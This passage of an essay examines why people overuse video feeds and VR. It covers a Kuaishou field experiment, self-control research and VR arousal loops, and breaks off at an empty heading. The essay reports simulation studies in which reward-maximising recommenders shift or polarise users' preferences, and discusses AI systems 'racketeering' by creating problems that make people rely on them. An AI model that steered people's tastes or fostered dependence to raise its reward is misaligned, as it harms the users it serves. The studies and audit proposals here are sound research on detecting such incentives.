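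The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the second group's, and their total use was 2.18% higher. Assuming the campaign affected use only through the clips, users who saw a clip because of the bonus increased their night-time use by an estimated 93%. The difference between the groups shrank after the campaign but lasted for weeks.

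| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | +13.82% | +6.93% | +4.95% | +4.80% | +3.60% |
| Total use | +2.07% | +0.86% | +0.94% | +0.85% | No clear effect |

The later effects on total use are close to the smallest that the experiment could detect, while those on night-time use are clear throughout.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". A system that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities shows them few celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Suppose it gives celebrities 20% of a feed when 60% would suit the user best, and changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than ten percentage points. Ordinary viewing might move the estimate to 24%, too little to change the feed. If the boosted clip and the viewing that follows provide better evidence,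 the estimate might move to 40%. The system would then raise the share to 40% and keep it there after the campaign.

The researchers could not inspect the recommender, so they tested this account by checking its observable consequences. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, which suggests that the bonus worked as intended. The mix of recommended videos changed, and the change lasted. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Topics that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most.

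The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in nearly all categories, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the rise should have been mainly in celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues think the broad rise fits a system that had become better at choosing videos within each category. Viewing of live-streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, which suggests that the clips had not made people fonder of the whole app.

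The experiment establishes that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. The share of celebrity videos was only 0.58% higher in the weeks after the campaign, a much smaller gain than for games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. It is also surprising that a system could learn so much about a person from one short clip. People who stayed up later during the campaign may have formed a habit, and if feeds differ between night and day, staying up would have changed the mix of videos they saw. The researchers reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and would not reshape the feed across 38 categories. The reminder may also have worked on some people. Among those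 who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night-time use was slightly lower in the treated group, though the result is only marginally significant.

Luo and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not ask users about sleep or satisfaction, so their study does not show whether users ended up better or worse off. Their mathematical model cannot settle this either. It assumes that people watch more when the videos suit them better, so any increase in viewing caused by a change of policy counts as a better match. Even videos that suit users better may leave them worse off, for example if they stay up late to watch.

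### When changing the user pays

Recommendations may also change users' tastes, which this account treats as fixed while the system learns about them. Suppose the driver has varied tastes and watches for 30 minutes a visit when the app shows him what he currently likes. If the app instead pushes a single topic, such as lorry crashes, he watches for only 20 minutes that evening, but he acquires a taste for crashes and watches for 40 minutes a visit from then on.

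| Driver's state | What the app does | Minutes this visit | State at next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tastes | Serves his tastes | 30 | Varied tastes |
| Varied tastes | Pushes crashes | 20 | Taste for crashes |
| Taste for crashes | Serves his tastes | 40 | Taste for crashes |

If the reward is minutes watched and γ is the discount factor, always serving his varied tastes is worth 30 / (1 − γ). Pushing crashes once and then serving the new taste is worth 20 + 40γ / (1 − γ), which is larger whenever γ is above 0.5. A myopic system compares only the immediate 30 and 20 minutes, so it leaves his tastes alone. With γ at 0.95, the totals are 600 and 780, so a system that maximises reward will change his tastes.

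This result depends on how easily he changes. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of working, recommending crashes until he acquires a taste for them is worth about 595, and serving his existing tastes is slightly better. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the change is bad for him. The figures would be the same if the app had introduced him to woodwork and he was grateful.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) developed this argument in simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They start with a recommender meant to predict clicks accurately. It can improve by learning to predict its users better or by making them easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that an algorithm itself causes in its data. The incentive to cause such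 a shift may exist but be hidden from a myopic system, because the benefits come too late to affect its training.

Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive. In one test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. They designed it to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should not have made the trade, and ordinary versions did not. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs now made the trade, because those that had made it earlier were receiving the larger rewards when the selection took place. A/B testing could have a similar effect. Even if every version of a feed predicts only the next response, a company that keeps whichever version has the highest use after several weeks could select one that changes its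 users.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift faster and further, but only among recommenders that were already fairly accurate. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each program between separate copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This method worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

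Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed of political articles. The system recommended 30 articles to each user from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and learned to maximise clicks. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own, which some studies of social media have found. For a left-wing user, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's views. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not try to polarise centrists because it had no way to do so. A crude policy earned similar rewards by trying sources at random for a third of the session and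 then staying with the most successful one, but the system still learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also scored what simulated users watched against preferences other than their final ones. They used the preferences users had at the start and, separately, those users would have developed with a feed of random items, as a stand-in for natural change.

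| System | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system performed best of the three on the usual measure, shown in the first column. But it had shifted users' preferences so far that its recommendations had negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The myopic system also shifted preferences, but less. A penalty for moving users away from both comparison points largely prevented the shift, but reduced engagement somewhat.

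A system can also raise engagement by changing people's circumstances. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, calls this racketeering. A system that earns more reward when people use it more may learn to create problems that make them rely on it. For example, an email assistant might make its users nervous about offending others, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions. The same could apply to chatbots trained on user feedback. In the two-state example, the driver's tastes might never change, but if he lost some of his friends by spending long evenings on the app, he might watch for 40 minutes because he had less else to do. A recommender could cause this without intending to, by repeating the choices that led to longer visits.

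### How far this applies to real feeds

The argument applies to a deployed system only if its reward extends beyond the current visit, as Kuaishou's does. Recommendations must also change people enough to outweigh any reward lost in changing them, and the system must detect that benefit in noisy data. The simulations cannot show that deployed systems meet either of these last two conditions. Krueger and colleagues simulated users whose interest in a topic grew whenever the recommender put it first. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the polarisation that their system exploited, and describe their model as highly abstract. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a planning system would manipulate preferences, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted manipulation occurs in practice.

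The field results have the opposite weakness. They record what real people watched and when they came back, but viewing and return visits could rise because the videos suited people better, because their tastes had changed or because they had less else to do. The sleep-reminder campaign shows that a small change to a feed can have lasting effects on behaviour, but the platform's staff chose that change, and they were trying to reduce use.

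Real systems may also be worse at manipulation than simulated ones. Kuaishou's 2023 system adjusts eight weights and does not select a sequence of topics, so it has less scope to lead someone gradually towards a new taste. If a change takes months to increase engagement, its effect is hard to detect because so many other things affect whether people return. However, the company can learn from hundreds of millions of users, and it would keep a policy that works without knowing why. Systems that maximise long-run engagement have an incentive to manipulate users, but there is little evidence so far about how often deployed systems do so.

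### What an audit would need

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a test that is useful in principle. An auditor would compare the system's policy with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its power to change people. A system that merely uncovers an existing taste, as in the forced-exploration account, would pass. No auditor can remove this effect in the real world, but a company could train a second copy of the system in a simulator with the effect switched off, though the result would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of how people change.

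Experiments on users could provide some of the evidence that a simulator lacks. For six months, a platform might give one group a feed optimised for long-term engagement and another a feed optimised only for immediate engagement, then give both the same varied selection for several weeks. If long-term optimisation had only matched videos to users' existing tastes more accurately, the groups should choose similar videos from that selection. Different choices would probably mean that the feeds had affected their tastes or habits. An auditor could also search the logs for recommendations that people were unlikely to enjoy at the time but that led to more viewing later. Ordinary exploration also produces some of these, but it should become less common once the system can predict a user's responses, whereas steering would continue for as long as it increased viewing.

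Even a lasting change in taste might not be manipulation, because people learn what they like by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and learns from whatever a provider offers. More experience does not always teach her more, because while some patterns of exposure reveal her preferences, others sustain a mistaken liking or keep her from learning about the alternatives. An audit would therefore have to check how varied the feed had been, ask users at the start what they wanted from it, and ask them later whether they were glad of the change.

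The auditor would also need the company's records of its A/B tests and what it counted as success, because selection between versions can favour manipulation even when no single version plans ahead. Critch and Russell describe a fictional audit that finds no fault because nobody can interpret the company's automated testing. Racketeering would be even harder to detect, because the problems it creates arise outside the app. A randomised comparison would have to track people's sleep and friendships as well as their viewing to find it.

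## Why people stay longer than they intend

The bus driver chose every video he watched, yet he spent two hours on an app he had meant to use for half an hour. This was partly because the app ranked videos accurately, so each new clip suited him well enough to seem worth another minute. The design of the screen also mattered, because it affected how often he had to decide whether to continue. He was also divided, since at half past nine he wanted both to stop and to see the next clip.

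### Features that remove stopping points or prompt a return

Someone who reached the bottom of an early web page had to click to get the next one, which gave them a moment to ask whether they wanted it. Infinite scroll removes that moment by loading more posts before the reader reaches the bottom. *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey* (Swift, 2026) reports that Aza Raskin, who invented the feature, told a New Mexico jury in February 2026 that he couldn't stop using it even though he understood the psychology behind it. Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told* reports his testimony in Tennessee's trial against Meta that he needed "less than 10 lines of code" for a time delay that broke the feature's grip. Such a delay is therefore easy to build, but one designer's testimony doesn't show how much less other people would scroll with it.

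Autoplay removes the pause at the end of a video by starting the next one unless the viewer stops it. A tired or undecided person therefore keeps watching, whereas without autoplay they would return to a menu and have to choose another video.

Notifications bring back people who have already left. Even short visits can be disruptive, since ten visits of three minutes take only half an hour but can interrupt ten other activities. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes research that treats notifications and app icons as cues: people learn that a reward usually follows, and come to open the app automatically. It also cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with some other important goal. Instagram's top data scientist told the Tennessee jury that the company wanted more "sessions" from teenagers, not more time, though he admitted that their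 time had been rising too (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*).

A streak counts the consecutive days on which someone has used an app or exchanged messages with a friend. Missing one day resets it to zero, so people lose more by staying away as the count grows. When two friends share a streak, either of them ends it for both by missing a day.

Unpredictable rewards make it harder to choose a good moment to stop. If every tenth video were excellent, a viewer could watch one of those and put the phone down. When the excellent videos come unpredictably, the next one might always be among them. Slot machines hold people's interest in a similar way. A feed can produce this pattern without anyone intending it, because no recommender predicts perfectly what a viewer will like and most are built to mix in some unfamiliar material.

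These mechanisms are plausible, but the trial testimony doesn't measure how much time each feature adds. A platform could measure this with an A/B test that switches the feature off. Evidence about one of Instagram's tools suggests that Meta's managers expected such changes to reduce use substantially.

### Time limits that few people switch on

Instagram's "Take a Break" tool suggests a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on the app's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, told an Oakland jury that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up the app's features for limiting excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Fewer than 0.165% switched on the break reminder and then took the break.

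Staff considered turning the tool on for everyone and letting people opt out. Volichenko said that Meta rejected this because it would hurt its core metrics, and that there was a lot of fear of large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. If managers had believed that teenagers didn't want breaks, they might have expected most of them to turn the tool off, with little effect on the metrics. Still, some of the feared decline could have come from teenagers who disliked the reminder but never got round to turning it off.

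The whistleblower Arturo Béjar made a similar complaint about "quiet mode", an optional Instagram setting that mutes notifications. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he compared it to an air bag that drivers have to turn on every time they get into the car.

Even people who set a limit may find it easy to ignore. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let users override a limit immediately. Both are weak commitment devices (tools people use to restrict their own later choices). According to *SwitchTube* (2026), earlier studies generally found that such tools reduce screen time more when they are stricter or add more friction. But if a limit is too strict, people may abandon the tool.

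The length of a time limit also matters. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment in which people with a low limit spent less time than people with none. It warns that a generous limit may increase use, perhaps because people treat it as a target. People who base their limit on the most time they would accept will tend to set a generous one.

### An experiment with bonuses and self-set limits

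In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of people's phone use comes from self-control problems. Between March and July 2020, they followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited through advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

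The researchers chose a quarter of the participants at random and offered them a bonus of $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This worked out at $2.50 for each hour given up. The participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

In a separate random draw, 60% of participants got a feature that let them set a daily limit on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and the software closed an app when its time ran out. A fifth of this group could extend a limit at once, three-fifths had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

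While the bonus lasted, it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. The limit feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About 89% of the group set a limit below their earlier use on at least some days, and 78% still had one in the final weeks.

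Participants valued three more weeks of access to the feature at $4.20 on average when offered real money in exchange for it. People who always did what they had planned would have no reason to pay for the feature, because they could stop without it.

Roughly half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set a limit. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

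The high take-up also contrasts with the two in 1,000 at Instagram. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study, and its surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. Even so, the contrast suggests that low use of a tool hidden in a settings menu is poor evidence that people don't want limits.

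### Separating habit from temptation

Heavy use can come from habit or temptation, which look the same in a usage log. Habit means that using an app today makes someone want to use it more tomorrow, while temptation leads people to use it more than they had planned. Habit alone need not be a problem, since someone can develop a taste for crosswords and be glad of it.

After the bonus ends, both groups face the same incentives, so any remaining difference between them is evidence of habit, carried over from the earlier weeks of lower use. The limits can reveal temptation because people set them a day ahead. Someone without temptation would use the apps for as long as they had planned, and a limit set at that level would not affect them.

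Allcott and colleagues then estimated the strength of temptation in dollars. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so a one-hour reduction would take a price of about $2.68. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If the limits removed temptation completely, its strength was

2.68 × 0.405 ≈ $1.09 an hour.

Temptation therefore increased use by as much as if someone had paid participants $1.09 for every hour they spent on the apps.

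Habit makes the long-run effect larger. According to the estimates, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and smaller amounts later, which sum to about 0.49. If removing temptation would eventually reduce use by x minutes a day, then

x = 24.3 + 0.49x

and x is about 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153. This is the source of the claim that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though the total also includes time in web browsers.

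About half of the 48 minutes comes directly from the experiment, and the other half comes from the model and is less certain. If habit strengthened the effect in this way, the limits should have reduced use more as the weeks passed, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Most of their alternative assumptions give a figure above 31%, but the 16% reduction that the limits produced is the safer estimate.

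People seem to understand habit better than they act on it. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. Acting on this knowledge would have meant cutting back before the paid weeks to make those weeks easier, but participants cut back only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who plans ahead fully. They also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even when the researchers had just told them their recent average.

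People vary widely around these averages. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Its data are from 2020, when the pandemic had increased screen time and short videos were less common, and no participants were under 18. A smaller experiment by Hoong (2021), which encouraged people to adopt self-control tools, also found signs of substantial self-control problems, according to Allcott and colleagues.

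### A user with an impulsive and a reflective part

Self-control problems weaken YouTube's 2012 inference that people who watch more are happier. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how such an inference can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, although the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

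Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each video, the impulsive part reacts first. With probability p it wants another, and the user watches one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Watching also uses up time that has a value elsewhere. If the time taken by one video is worth 1, the expected number of videos in a visit is

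1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the reflective part's valuation of the visit is

(v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos that the driver wants on reflection. The second covers the videos he watches after he has had enough, because the impulsive part of him keeps watching. Each of these gives him no benefit and lowers the value of the visit by 1. If he expects a visit to have negative value, he doesn't open the app.

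Suppose v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. The driver watches ten videos he wants, gaining 0.5 from each, then loses 1 by watching one he doesn't want, so his visit is worth 4. The table shows what happens if the company changes the feed.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per visit | His own valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 9 |
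| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder to stop, but more enjoyable | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still to stop, equally enjoyable | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

When the feed holds his interest for longer, he spends more time on it and gets more value from it. When the feed becomes harder to leave but no better, he watches three more videos and loses three-quarters of the value. He also watches 14 videos on the next feed, but he values it at 6 because each video is more enjoyable. A company that looked only at the length of his visits could not tell these two feeds apart. It would also miss an improvement that made each video better without making him want more of them, because v doesn't appear in the first formula.

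The model also explains why a heavy user might suddenly delete an app. If v stays at 1.5 and q at 0.9, visits grow longer as p rises, until p reaches about 0.83. At that point the driver watches 15 videos and the visit is worth nothing to him. If p goes any higher, he stops opening the app, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero. If the company can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no net benefit.

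Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective part of a user's mind can predict how visits will turn out, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that their participants underestimated temptation by about a quarter. Real users may therefore keep opening an app after it has stopped being worth it, and the company might never see the warning that the model predicts.

In this account, autoplay and infinite scroll give the impulsive part more control, while an enforced break gives the reflective part a chance to decide. The effect of autoplay and infinite scroll on the user depends on the material. For example, autoplay in a language course might help someone finish a lesson they had planned to do.

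### Staying because other people stay

Other people can also keep someone on an app. Suppose a student would value her social life at $100 a month if nobody in her class used an app, at $90 if everybody did, and at $40 if everybody but her did. She would need at least $50 a month to leave alone, but she would pay up to $10 a month for the whole class to leave together. Anyone who saw only that she refused $45 a month to quit would conclude that the app made her better off.

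Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of trap. According to the summary in Allcott and colleagues' brief, users report gaining from social media when they consider their own use in isolation, but the total effect on welfare is negative once the researchers count the harm to people who don't use it. Users who would prefer that the platform didn't exist may still have good reason to stay, because leaving alone could cut them off from others. A better time-limit tool would not help the student much, since she is following her own plan.

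Some parents have addressed a similar problem with "Wait Until 8th", an American pledge not to give children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined.

These traps can also make self-control problems worse. If one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to their friends, the friends use it more and form habits too. Allcott and colleagues left this out of their model, so the total effect of temptation could be larger than they estimate. The driver who watches strangers restore axes, however, would lose little social contact by leaving. As platforms rely more on professional creators and AI-generated videos, and less on posts from friends, some of this social pressure may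 weaken.

### The case for trusting people's choices

A defender of these services can reply that people know their own lives, and that what they do is better evidence of what they want than what they say in a survey. Many people say they should exercise more, which is easy to say. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Only 5% had already installed an app to limit their use, though such apps were easy to get. If overuse bothered people as much as critics suggest, more of them might have installed one.

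The $4.20 valuation counters part of this argument, because participants made that choice with real money at stake. But the sum is small, and so is the estimated loss from temptation. The loss rises from almost nothing in the first unplanned minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour in the last, so it averages about half that rate, or 22 cents a day over 24.3 minutes. The 2026 brief estimates the total at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users.

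The same brief cites estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. If these estimates are right, people can overuse a service and still be much better off with it. The participants were also willing to give up 56 minutes a day for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that they didn't value that time highly, whether they spent it on the apps or elsewhere.

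Some of the net benefit to users can come from the ranking itself. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. A rule that made every feed impersonal would remove benefits like these along with any harm.

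The large surplus estimates are convincing only if people's valuations are reliable. Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In the example above, the student would say $50, and a researcher who added up such answers would record a large benefit from an app that leaves the whole class worse off. The smaller estimate of the loss from temptation also has gaps. It uses the 24 minutes measured in the experiment rather than the 48 the model predicts in the long run. It also leaves out any lasting effects of heavy use, which could include worse concentration or closer contact with distant friends. Allcott and colleagues say they therefore can't fully account for people's gains and losses.

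### What "addiction" means here

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit and self-control problems, which can be mild or severe. Allcott and colleagues found both in their average participant. Psychiatrists use the word more narrowly. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use is an average across all participants, so it does not mean that 31% of people are ill.

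Questionnaires can make phone addiction look very common. In the same study, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one of the milder signs. But one of these signs was checking the phone on waking. More than 70% did this, and it may mean only that the phone was also their alarm clock. The 41% who often or always had at least one of the more severe signs, such as losing sleep or feeling anxious without the phone, are more concerning, though one frequent symptom is still weak evidence of a disorder.

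Calling people addicted may also affect them. Nautilus reports an experiment in which Instagram users who had just read about addiction felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more than users who had not. They also wanted more strongly to cut back, which might help some of them. The researchers worry that people who believe they are addicted will doubt they can stop, when many have a habit they could weaken with small changes to their surroundings. Raskin generally avoided the word "addiction" in his New Mexico testimony.

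Allcott and colleagues suggest a more useful distinction for judging a particular feature. Some features increase use because people enjoy the app more and would choose in advance to spend more time on it. Others increase use even though people would choose in advance not to have them. A platform could test this by asking users on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week. If the people whose viewing rises most with autoplay usually decline it, autoplay is probably making their self-control problems worse.

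## Virtual reality and content generated for one user

While he was on his phone, the bus driver could have looked up and seen the kitchen clock. In a virtual-reality (VR) headset, he would see a clock only if the software displayed one. A headset puts a display in front of each eye, blocks most of the view of the room and redraws the scene whenever the wearer's head moves. Many headsets can also show the room through cameras, but the software controls that view too.

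### What a headset changes

Hiding a wearer's surroundings can help them do what they planned to do. Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, interviewed ten owners of Apple's Vision Pro headset, most of whom used it for work. Seven said that hiding their surroundings helped them concentrate. One found it harder to concentrate because he was always aware of wearing the headset, and two mentioned new distractions, such as new apps. The headset removes whatever competes with the software for the wearer's attention, which helps when the software is something they need to use, such as a spreadsheet they have to finish.

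A headset also produces presence, the feeling of being inside a virtual place. In *Hooked on the metaverse?* (2022), Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann distinguish this from embodiment, the feeling that an avatar's body is one's own. Head tracking, a separate image for each eye and a wide field of view strengthen presence, while an avatar whose hands move with the wearer's strengthens embodiment. Earlier research had linked both feelings to stronger emotional responses, and presence to greater enjoyment. The same car chase may therefore be more exciting in a headset than on a phone.

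A headset also collects different data from a phone. It has to measure the position of the head many times a second to draw the scene correctly, and most headsets track the hands as well. Some also track the eyes, with cameras that can measure pupil size. Pupils widen with excitement or mental effort, as well as in the dark. The driver's phone recorded that he watched the axe video twice, while a headset could record which part of the axe he looked at, whether he leaned towards it, and when his pupils widened.

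### A feedback loop that responds to the body

These signals could feed a faster version of the loop that trains a recommender. Suppose the driver steers a lorry down a mountain road in a game built to raise his arousal (how alert or stirred up his body is).

The software starts by measuring him at rest. Because the headset supplies nearly all the light that reaches his eyes, the software can learn how wide his pupils usually are at each level of brightness and subtract that from later readings. It then combines the signals into one estimate, for example

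A = 0.5P + 0.3H + 0.2M

where P is pupil size, H is heart rate and M is head movement, each measured in standard deviations above his normal level. If P is 1.5, H is 1 and M is 0.5, his arousal is 1.15. Next, the software predicts what would happen if it changed the scene, makes one of the changes, and takes new readings a few seconds later. If his arousal rises more than predicted, it becomes more likely to make similar changes in future. Over an evening it could run hundreds of these small experiments on one person.

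The choice of objective matters here as much as it does in a feed. Suppose the software has three options:

| Next scene | Predicted arousal | Chance he stops within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Same road | 1.15 | 10% |
| Steeper road, louder engine | 1.60 | 6% |
| The brakes fail | 2.40 | 25% |

In a driving game, a system that maximises arousal would make the player's brakes fail, while one that maximises playing time would choose a steeper road. Arousal is a poor measure of enjoyment, since terror and anger raise it too. A company that wanted people to play for longer would probably treat excitement as one prediction among several, much as a feed treats likes, and might find that people stay longest when quiet stretches follow the frightening ones.

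Some of this equipment is already on sale. Consumer headsets track the head and hands, and the Vision Pro also tracks the eyes so that wearers can select things by looking at them. Apple tells apps what a wearer selects but not where they looked beforehand, so outside developers could not build the loop from gaze on that device. Meta's Quest Pro has eye tracking too, but it will get its last system update by March 2027, according to *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* (Luna, 2026). The newer Quest 3 and 3S lack eye tracking. Measuring heart rate usually takes a separate watch or chest strap. The 2015 horror game *Nevermind* used such a sensor in a simple loop, but it became harder when players grew tense, to reward them for calming down.

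Inferring how someone feels from their eyes is still mostly laboratory work, and much of it concerns sickness. *Gaze Under Strain* (2026) and *How Early Can You Tell?* (2026) analyse eye movements from an experiment in which people travelled through a virtual environment for up to 20 minutes. The participants rated their discomfort every minute, so the researchers could relate changes in gaze to changes in how people felt. A headset that detected sickness early could slow the scene down, which would spare the wearer some nausea and also keep them playing.

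Nobody has shown that a company both learns what excites each customer and uses that to hold them for longer. *Caution: metaverse ahead*, an opinion piece by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that AI in virtual worlds could control everything a person sees, hears and touches, and so monopolise attention more effectively than social media does. It offers no data to support this. *Invisible Risks in Virtual Reality* (Kieffer, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of warning people about "overengagement" and about profiling from body data, using a lecture in one study and short illustrated stories in another. Participants' comments showed that they recognised manipulation and loss of agency in what they were told. These findings are useful for designing warnings, but the research did not measure how often overengagement happens.

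The loop also has a practical weakness because its signals are ambiguous. Pupils widen when a person does mental arithmetic, and a head may turn quickly because of something in the real room. Errors can matter more in a headset than in a recommender, where one misread signal wastes a few seconds. If a headset misclassifies nausea as excitement and speeds up the scene, the user may stop using it for the day.

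### Losing track of time

People wearing a headset can't see a clock or the light fading outside, so they may stay longer than they mean to even if the software does nothing to keep them there. Grayson Mullen, then an undergraduate, began to study this after a VR game left him unable to tell whether ten minutes had passed or forty. UC Santa Cruz's *Virtual reality warps your sense of time* describes the experiment he and the psychologist Nicolas Davidenko published in 2021. They asked 41 students to play a maze game once in a headset and once on an ordinary monitor, in random order, and to stop each time when they felt that five minutes had passed.

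In that first round, students who started in the headset played 72.6 seconds (28.5%) longer than those who started on the monitor. If the percentage is relative to the monitor group's time, the monitor group stopped after about four and a quarter minutes and the headset group after nearly five and a half. The headset group would then have overshot the target by less than half a minute, and much of the gap would be due to the monitor group stopping early.

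Students who used the headset second showed no such effect. Mullen and Davidenko think people reused their first estimate in the second round. That is plausible, but it means the finding rests on a comparison between two groups of about twenty. Even if the effect held for longer sessions, it would turn a planned half-hour into about 39 minutes, far short of the driver's two hours.

Other experiments have found no effect, or the opposite one. In *Validating virtual reality for time perception research*, Bogon, Högerl and colleagues (2023) had people produce set intervals, such as eight seconds, in a real room and a virtual one. They concluded that VR changed people's expectations about how long physical processes take, but not their sense of time. The review *The Role of Temporality in Virtual Reality Interventions for Depressive Episodes* describes a study by Igarzábal and colleagues in which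 83 students believed they were waiting for an experimenter to set up equipment. Those who waited seven and a half minutes in a virtual waiting room were more bored than those in a real one and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, felt that time passed more slowly.

In *Virtual Embodiment Using 180° Stereoscopic Video*, people who had spent three minutes in a headset guessed that it had been more than five. Those who had experienced the scene from the body of a seven-year-old guessed nearly seven minutes. These participants estimated the time afterwards, while Mullen's kept track as they played, and the two methods can produce different estimates.

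The activity therefore seems to matter more than the headset. Time can feel shorter in an absorbing maze and longer in an empty waiting room. Davidenko suggests that people keep time partly by their heartbeat and other bodily rhythms, which they may notice less when they cannot see their own body. ISPR's *When virtual reality makes time fly (and when it doesn't)* gives a different explanation, based on later experiments, that the important factor is the feeling of being small in a vast space. Mullen worries that headsets could become "like a virtual casino" and suggests that games show a clock at regular intervals. A clock would be easy to add and would help whichever explanation is right.

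### Problematic use among frequent users

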